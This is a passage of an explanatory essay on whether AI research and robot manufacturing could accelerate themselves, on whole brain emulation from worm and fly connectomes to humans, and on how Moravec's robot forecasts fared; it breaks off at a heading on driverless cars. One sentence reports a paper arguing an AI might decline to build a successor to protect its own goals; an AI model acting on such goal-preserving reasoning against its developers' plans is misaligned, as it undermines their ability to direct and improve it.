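Some people now use "singularity" to mean something much weaker than improvement too fast for people to foresee or steer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI developers believed the singularity had arrived, and defined it as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It may well have begun by that standard, but the standard is low, since computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades.

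The idea of industry that copies itself developed separately. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself. In 1980 a NASA study sketched a factory on the Moon that would grow from an initial 100 tonnes of equipment and duplicate itself in about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) combined the two ideas in *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought that they call a rough research note. They expect an industrial explosion to follow an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. In its first stage, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots run factories without people, and in the third, nanotechnology builds products on a molecular scale.

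### Is AI research speeding itself up?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out the case for the first step. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

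Software can be copied, which is why automation might matter so much. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of a researcher's work. Dividing one by the other gives

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 million

researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

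More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation for the quality of AI software, A:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ/β is below 1, progress fades even with full automation. If it is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. Averages from three fields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

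4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

If the doublings continued forever, the same formula would make A infinite after about 19 months. This would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, and no real process could reach it. Chan and colleagues say that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can only work so fast. Toby Ord adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such growth is possible only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. The ninth doubling in the calculation would take about 15 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows by how much.

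The estimates of λ/β are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% range includes values below 1, which would mean progress fades. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

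return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests. They put the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

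To estimate the actual gain, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff had reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, and the earlier model had not helped at all, the gain would be

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point.

Those 16 points would have had to make research about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be strengthening. Their 9% is an average since early 2025, so the latest points may have a larger effect.

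Two of the paper's authors, in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" (METR, 2026). Experts disagree about how to interpret the trend. A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who expect full automation of AI research and others who regard AI as one more software tool. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system capable of building a more capable successor might have reason not to, because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals.

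AI speeds up some AI research, but the loop still depends on human researchers and new chips. I don't find the 9% reassuring about the 2030s, because a few generations of models could change it.

### From better AI to better robots

Faster AI research might not help robots much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as writing code and improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. If only the narrow capabilities improve quickly, AI could solve old problems in mathematics while robots still couldn't connect a cable. Someone has to try out a robot's grip on a real object, whereas a computer can check a proof or a program in seconds.

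Optimists think robots need only a few more physical skills. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI can already chain them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. According to the same article, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not designed for robots, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Assembling a robot requires more precision than painting, because a slightly misplaced gear can ruin a joint.

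Assembling a robot from finished parts is also much easier than making the parts. A robot that can do a job once may not be able to do it hundreds of times a day for years. The best humanoid result in unfamiliar homes is only 56% of chores completed.

Simulation lets robots practise far faster than they could in reality. It works well for movements that a computer can model accurately, such as gymnastics, but a robot trained this way may fall when it meets an unexpected kerb. Learned simulators, or world models, cover more situations but work poorly in those missing from their training data. Real robots have to collect the remaining data in real time.

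More robots would help with this too. A robotics executive told the Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains video. This looks exaggerated if it refers to hours of footage. YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 a day, while 10,000 robots with one camera each could record at most 240,000 hours a day. Such a fleet would still collect far more robot data than anyone has now, so the second step of the argument partly depends on the third.

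### How many robots could factories make by 2030?

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. They assumed that demand would surge from the end of 2027 and that money would not limit production. The last two columns give their estimates of the yearly production rate factories could reach by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable by end of 2030 | More ambitious |
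|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The doubling time for humanoids is misleading because production started from almost nothing. If production kept doubling at that rate, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection that Denain and Rivière treat as highly speculative. Most buyers don't yet use humanoids for productive work. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that over three-fifths of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went into entertainment, research or gathering data.

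Wartime production shows how quickly factories can respond to a surge in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after mobilisation. The figures were 2.57 and 4.47 for American tanks, and 1.32 and 1.91 for Soviet tanks. In these three cases, which Denain and Rivière consider among the most comparable, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber production grew faster, but the United States still took four years to build the industry.

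They applied these factors to humanoids. They assumed that production would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and would then be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. The wartime factors raise that growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year, so production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year after three years.

Denain and Rivière's own estimate is lower because new factories take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is unlimited. A new factory in the West usually takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity.

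The lower estimate, 1.5 to 3 million a year, does not depend on wartime acceleration. If production of 200,000 kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030. However, customers would have to want that many humanoids, and the robots would have to be good enough to be worth buying.

Among components, the tightest limit is precision gears. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer, a compact set of gears, trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, including about six of the planetary type, which bear heavy loads in joints such as the hips. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for

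3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids,

if nobody else bought any. This is still about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Production of reducers can also expand, because they require precision to micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. Elaborate hands would use up much of the gain. Tesla's latest Optimus design has about 50 actuators per hand, which could triple the number of reducers in a robot.

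Other parts would soon become scarce too. Torque sensors, which measure turning force in the joints, are now supplied in numbers sufficient for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras would not be scarce, since the world already makes about 7 billion a year.

The factories that assemble humanoid robots would need few workers relative to their output. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Even at the upper end, each factory worker would produce more than 80 robots a year. Replacing all 120,000 workers with humanoids would take little more than 1% of a year's production, if the robots worked as well as people. Robots that only assembled other robots would therefore save little labour. To speed up growth much, they would also have to work in mines, gear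 factories, power stations and machine-tool firms.

### The road to a billion robots

Suppose that factories make 5 million general-purpose robots in 2030, at the lower end of the more ambitious range, and that production grows by a fixed fraction g every year. After n years of production, counting 2030 as the first, the total built is

5 million × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g.

For a growth rate of 25%, the total passes a billion when 1.25ⁿ reaches 51, which happens in the 18th year. The result depends heavily on the rate:

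| Growth in production per year | Production doubles every | Total passes a billion in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2061 |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 2047 |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 2041 |

A growth rate of 25% is not extraordinary, since it lies between the recent rates for wheeled robots and drones. But it would be difficult to sustain for 17 years in a product much more complicated than a vacuum cleaner. The starting point matters less, since growth of 25% would still bring the total to a billion in 2052 if factories made only 1.5 million robots in 2030.

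This calculation counts every robot built, including those that have worn out. If each lasted five years, the number in service would pass a billion in 2049 instead of 2047. Production would then have to stay at 200 million a year to replace those that wore out.

It also leaves out materials and energy. At 60 kilograms each, a billion robots would weigh 60 million tonnes, less than the cars the world makes in a year, so ordinary metals should not run out. Magnets for the motors might be harder to supply. If each robot used 500 watts for 20 hours a day, a billion would need about 3,650 terawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of the electricity the world now generates.

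Someone would also have to buy the robots. In the 25% case, factories would make about 220 million robots in 2047, more than twice the number of cars they make now. At $20,000 each, these would cost $4.4 trillion a year, roughly 4% of what the world economy now produces. Robots that did a full day's work would easily repay this, but if they worked at a third of human speed and needed regular help, they might not, and demand could level off long before a billion.

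Even growth of 50% a year is only exponential, because the doubling time stays the same. The fourth step in the argument requires the doubling time to shrink.

### Robots as their own labour force

In an ordinary economy, a company that doubles its machines soon runs out of people to operate them. If robots can operate them, machines and workers can double together. A factory that copies itself also needs no new invention for each copy, whereas AI research needs new ideas to keep improving. This may be why Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, treat the case for self-improvement as stronger in physical industry than in software.

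Growth could accelerate before the robots are ready if AI told human workers what to do. *The industrial explosion* suggests that this could double what each worker produces, triple output through better-run organisations, and double the number of manual workers as people left office jobs. Together these changes would multiply output by 12, which the essay rounds to about ten. All three numbers are guesses, and the tripling is especially generous because a well-run firm still has to wait for its suppliers.

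An estimate based on existing industry is stronger evidence. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. The result is a doubling roughly every year.

A much cruder calculation shows why this is not absurd. The world's buildings, machines and vehicles are worth roughly three times its yearly output. If all of that output went into making more of them, they would increase by a third each year and double in 2.4 years. If robots also ran the same machines at night and this doubled output, the doubling time would fall to about 16 months. Both figures assume that people consume nothing. If people kept half of the doubled output, the doubling time would go back to 2.4 years.

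With a doubling time of one year, 5 million robots would become a billion in less than eight years. If better designs made each doubling 20% shorter than the last, reaching a billion would take about four years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling every week, but that could not last long, because twenty weekly doublings would turn 10 million robots into 10 trillion, and natural resources would limit growth.

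### What robots cannot hurry

The physical loop will probably be much slower than the software loop, even on Forethought's account. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

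Greater intelligence also can't eliminate some delays. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time. An engineer can test whether a gear will last five years by running it under heavier loads, but has to wait to be sure that the faster test gives the right answer. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and much of that time is spent on surveys, permits and finance.

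Suppose a new gear factory takes 24 months, of which three go on permits and safety tests that robots cannot shorten. If robots did everything else ten times faster, the project would take

3 + 21/10 = 5.1 months,

which is not quite five times faster. If they did everything else instantly, it would still take three months. Ord's condition for a singularity, that the time round the loop approaches zero, therefore fails in a factory much sooner than it does in software.

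Governments could speed up permits, but the public may want them slowed. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A robot industry that doubled every year would need far more land and electricity and threaten far more jobs.

Most of the evidence above seems to favor the slower case for the next 20 years, because robots cannot yet do the work needed to build more robots, and most of the industries they depend on grow slowly. The slower case is weaker as a claim about what is possible later. Even if a factory system took at least three months to double, it could still grow 16-fold in a year. That is far short of a singularity but much faster than any growth governments have had to regulate.

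## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would copy a working brain into software, which could then control a robot. The singularity scenario depends instead on machines that people or other machines design and train. Neuroscientists have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has 86 billion. Nobody has yet fully emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

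### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into a technical proposal after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

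The roadmap's main hypothesis is that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a list of its parts and connections, and a rule for how each part responds to its inputs. The work has five steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into thin slices.
2. Photograph every slice under a microscope.
3. Trace each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring map, called a connectome.
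4. Work out how each neuron and connection behaves.
5. Run the whole model on a computer and connect it to a real or virtual body.

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. The workshop's consensus was that images should show details as small as 5 nanometres, in slices 50 nanometres thick. Slicing a human brain about 93 millimetres high would produce nearly 1.9 million slices and destroy the brain.

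Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad descriptions of mental processes down to quantum physics. Most workshop participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. The dates below are the roadmap's estimates of when a supercomputer would be fast enough to emulate a human brain.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Fast enough by |
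|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's electrical pulses and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

Whole brain emulation works only if detail below some level can be ignored. In a computer, the result of a calculation depends on whether each bit is 0 or 1, and small changes in voltage make no difference. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny eddies can change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turn out to be like turbulent water in this respect.

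The forecast for level 4 was nearly right, since the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a map of a brain's actual wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed at which processors exchange data are now tighter hardware limits than computing speed.

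### Forty years with a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published a map of its nervous system, which they had traced by hand on printed images. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects the next, and 600 direct electrical junctions. An ordinary home computer can simulate a network of this size, but no program reproduces all of the worm's behaviour, which includes finding food, learning to avoid harmful smells and sleeping.

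The OpenWorm project, launched in 2011, built a virtual worm that crawls, but its simulated neurons got no feedback from its body. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added that feedback, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical. It includes only 136 neurons, and because the map of the worm's neural connections does not give their strengths, its designers had to adjust them until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

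The map also leaves out signals that bypass the synapses. Neurons release peptides, small molecules that can affect cells the neurons aren't directly connected to. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs, and the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Either many of those differences don't matter, or an accurate emulation needs a map and measurements from the same animal.

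Learning the worm's neural activity directly from recordings would take far more data than anyone has. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The fly

FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, appeared in 2024 and contains more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, but people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

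FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026, AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* reported that a team led from Harvard and Princeton had mapped an adult fly's whole central nervous system. A map of the male fly's central nervous system followed in September. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* counts 166,691 neurons in it, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives 125 million connections. Even with newer software, the reconstruction took 44 person-years of work, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

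In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model. Every neuron in it follows the same simple rule:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input.

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly it drifts back to rest. If the input pushes V past a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to the neurons it connects to and resets. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

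w × Aᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses on the map, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. The factor w is the same for the entire brain. It was the only number the team fitted, choosing a value at which activating the fly's sugar sensors made a motor neuron in its mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum.

The model then got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. This is strong evidence that a fly's wiring determines much of its behaviour, at least in two well-studied circuits. But the model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, while a living brain is always active. The model therefore falls short of the roadmap's definition of a basic working emulation, which requires a substantial range of natural brain activity, such as sleep or wakefulness. An emulation of a particular individual, with most of its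 memories and skills, is two levels above a basic one.

### Did anyone upload a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video showing a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, alongside an animation of its simulated brain. The company had connected a model like Shiu's to a simulated body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

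The body model produced more of the fly's movement than the video suggests. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the original scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons that move the legs. Instead, signals from the brain model triggered movement patterns in the body model. The brain model's connections also never change, so the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories.

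Cuarto Poder reports that the system reproduced behaviour with 91% accuracy, while Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95% for the underlying model. The 91% matches the result of earlier tests by Shiu, a senior scientist at Eon and a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report. Those tests did not involve a virtual body, so the figure is weak evidence of how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies wants researchers to agree on definitions and tests before anyone makes such claims.

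After the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined how they worked. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trained policy, which could have learned the game without the fly's wiring. Developers could check whether the wiring explains the fly's skill by scrambling the connections and seeing if it still plays as well.

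### What a wiring map leaves out

Mineault notes that a count of synapses omits, among other things, the strength and delay of each one and the electrical properties of each neuron. Suppose ten synapses act at once on a neuron that fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. The neuron fires if each synapse adds 0.8 millivolts (8 in total) but not if each adds 0.5 (5 in total), and a map that records only the number of synapses would be the same in both cases.

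Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but few of the molecules that determine its strength. Shiu's team avoided this problem by giving every synapse in the fly model the same strength, w. If each synapse had its own strength, the model would need more than 50 million values, and a human brain has an estimated 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses.

In principle, researchers could measure how neurons affect one another by activating one neuron at a time and recording the others. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of these pairs are directly connected, so measuring the remaining 2 million or so may be feasible. In a mouse, the best optical methods record about a million neurons, or about 1% of the brain, and can resolve individual cells only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, surgeons can insert a probe that records up to about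 100 neurons at once.

Mapping is much easier to scale up than recording because preserved tissue can be stored for years before imaging, whereas recording requires a living brain. As a result, step 4, working out behaviour from structure, is the least understood part of the roadmap.

The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex with 14.2 billion synapses, placing the connections by statistical rules because no complete map existed. The simulated activity resembled that of real tissue in several experiments. But different combinations of settings can produce similar activity, so a good match does not show that a model's settings are right.

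Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, then applying them to larger brains. Suitable data now exist. Google and its partners have released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and whole-brain activity of one young zebrafish. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January of that year, however, people had checked only about 1,700 of the long output fibres.

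Nobody knows whether rules learned from a fish would hold in a person. A human emulation would also need accurate rules for how connections between neurons change with experience. Without them, it would have a lifetime of memories but be unable to form new ones.

### From fly to mouse to human

The table compares four nervous systems. Its data figures assume images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and two bytes per point.

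| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | About 5,000 | Over 50 million | About 260 billion | 100–1,000 trillion |
| Volume to scan | 0.002–0.006 mm³ (whole body) | 0.04 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data | 4–12 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2.4 billion terabytes |
| Mapped so far | All | All | 1 mm³ of cortex | 1 mm³ of cortex, mostly unchecked |

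The mouse's synapse count is a rough estimate that assumes the whole brain is as densely connected as the mapped cubic millimetre.

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. If people had to correct a human map at FlyWire's rate, they would need

33 × 86,000,000,000 / 140,000 ≈ 20 million years of labour.

Automation has already made mapping neurons much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Even these figures are optimistic, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

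In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, made a similar estimate for the mouse. It put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and human correction at $7 billion to $21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation report, now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he credits three advances. A swelling gel enlarges the tissue twentyfold, so ordinary light can show its details. Protein labels give neurons distinct colours. Google's PATHFINDER software traces the neurons with fewer errors.

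His figure comes to about $1.40 per neuron, 70 times less than the recent fish work cost, and no one has mapped a whole brain at that price. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so if costs rose in proportion to volume, his method would cost $240 billion for the first person. Scaling Wellcome's figures the same way gives $17 trillion to $51 trillion. Each further person would need a new scan because every brain is different.

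Running the model would probably be cheaper than making the map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total. At the same rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of today's largest AI chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. A level 6 model would need far more.

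### When might it happen?

Schons finds it plausible that readers of his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within "the next few decades". Januszewski and Jain, who work on Google's brain maps, say modelling a human brain "remains out of reach" and give no date. Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

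Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a 2025 paper. Their median guesses for the first emulation were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

Extrapolating from past progress in mapping gives a similar answer. The largest complete map grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 140,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that pace, a mouse map would arrive around 2063 and a human one around 2106. If Schons is right and someone completes a mouse map by 2035, the doubling time since 2024 would be 1.2 years, and the same pace would lead to a human map by about 2048.

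However, a map is only the third of the five steps, and the worm still has not been emulated 40 years after it was mapped. The median guess of 2125 therefore seems more realistic than a date within the next few decades, unless superhuman AI greatly speeds up neuroscience. A map of the mouse brain within the working life of today's students is much more likely.

### Would the copy be conscious, and would it be the same person?

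Even if an emulation talked and acted exactly as the original person did, that would not settle whether it felt anything. Functionalist philosophers think it would be conscious, because they believe consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, whatever they are made of. David Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the chips could not support consciousness, it would have to either vanish when one particular neuron was replaced or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed, and Chalmers finds both implausible.

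John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. In his view, consciousness is a biological process like digestion, and a program that models the process does not carry it out. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like a calculation, which is the same on any machine, or more like these physical processes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a successful emulation would be persuasive evidence that it is more like a calculation. But Searle's supporters could accept that an emulation would behave like a person and still deny that it was conscious.

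A separate problem is whether the emulation would be the same person as the original. If a future scanner left the original unharmed, the person and the emulation would both remember sitting down to be scanned, but they would be two people, so they could not both be identical to the one who sat down. Some philosophers conclude that the emulation is only a copy, in which case a scan that destroys the brain kills the person. Derek Parfit argued that continuity of memories and character matters in survival, rather than identity, and an emulation could have that continuity. Someone deciding whether to undergo a destructive scan would have to choose between these views, and the emulation could not settle the matter afterwards, since it would remember being the original either way.

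### An emulation in a robot body

People choose the goals of every robot now in service. A passenger tells a Waymo car where to go, and scientists tell Perseverance which rocks to drill. An emulation would have the aims of the person it was copied from, including ones unrelated to its job. It could refuse a task, ask for wages or quit. If it were conscious, switching it off or editing it to make it obedient would raise the same moral questions as doing so to a human.

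At first, the emulation would not fit inside the robot. Nine thousand AI chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each would use nearly 13 megawatts, so the emulation would have to run in a data centre and control the body over a network. This would be teleoperation with software as the operator. It could work well within a city but not on Mars, where the signal delay from Earth would be the same as for a human driver.

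A robot controlled by an emulated human mind would still have the limits of its body. Its motors would overheat and its battery would run down. With few touch sensors in the robot's hands, the emulation might fumble, as a woman did when she tried to light a match with anaesthetised fingertips. It would also have to learn to use limbs and senses unlike a human's.

The greatest practical advantage of whole brain emulation would be copying. A surgeon takes more than ten years to train, but an emulation of one could run in a thousand places as soon as there were enough computers. Sandberg and Bostrom think the economic effects could be immense. The copies would begin with the same skills, the same aims and the same claim to the original surgeon's house and family, but would become different people as their experiences diverged.

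## Dated forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

People have been predicting general-purpose robots for about 70 years, and nearly all of the predicted dates that have passed were too early. According to Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, experts in the 1950s expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two, but robot vacuum cleaners became popular only in the 2000s. Sceptics have also been wrong, mostly because they underestimated how quickly learning could improve a particular skill.

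### Moravec's four generations

Hans Moravec, who wrote that article in 2008, set out one of the most detailed timetables. He based it on computing power, starting with the human retina. From his work on robot vision, he knew that a program needs at least 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina makes about 10 million such detections a second, so a computer would need

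10,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

to match it, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing circuitry. Scaling up by weight gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded to 100 million. He then estimated the power of several animals' brains in the same way, and expected robots to gain each animal's abilities as computers caught up.

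The 2008 article dates only the first generation (2010) and the last (2040). *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) had given later dates for all four generations. The 2008 article's earlier dates probably come from a version that Moravec published in 1999.

| Generation | Animal | Computing power (2008) | Expected ability | Date given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 20,000 MIPS | Almost any simple chore, if someone writes the program | 2020 |
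| Second | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Improves on the job through reward and penalty | About 2033 |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | Learns quickly by rehearsing in simulation | About 2043 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning | About 2053 |

Moravec's first generation of robots is overdue by either timetable. He described a machine the size of a person that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robots in the laboratory still struggle to lift a rubbish bag out of a bin and close it.

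His forecast for computers was much better. In 2008 he expected an ordinary computer to reach human-level power in 20 or 30 years. That power arrived early, though without the skill he expected it to bring. A graphics card that cost about $2,000 in 2025 performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction.

Moravec may have underestimated how much computing a brain does. His estimate for a guppy rose from 1,000 MIPS in 2003 to 10,000 in 2008. But even a fast computer needs a program, and nobody knew how to write one for most chores. Moravec allowed for this possibility, writing that if robots had enough computing power but still lacked some animal skill, scientists would have to work out what was missing.

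The abilities also did not arrive in the predicted order. Developers already train robots with rewards and in simulation, and language models can reason about abstract problems, but no robot is versatile enough to do almost any simple chore.

Moravec's forecast for one product was accurate. In 2003 he imagined small vacuum cleaners that would learn their way around a home, recharge themselves and empty their own dust containers, and he expected the technology to reach consumer prices within ten years. Vacuum cleaners that mapped rooms with a laser were on sale by 2010, and self-emptying ones became common about a decade later.

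### The driverless cars promised for 2020

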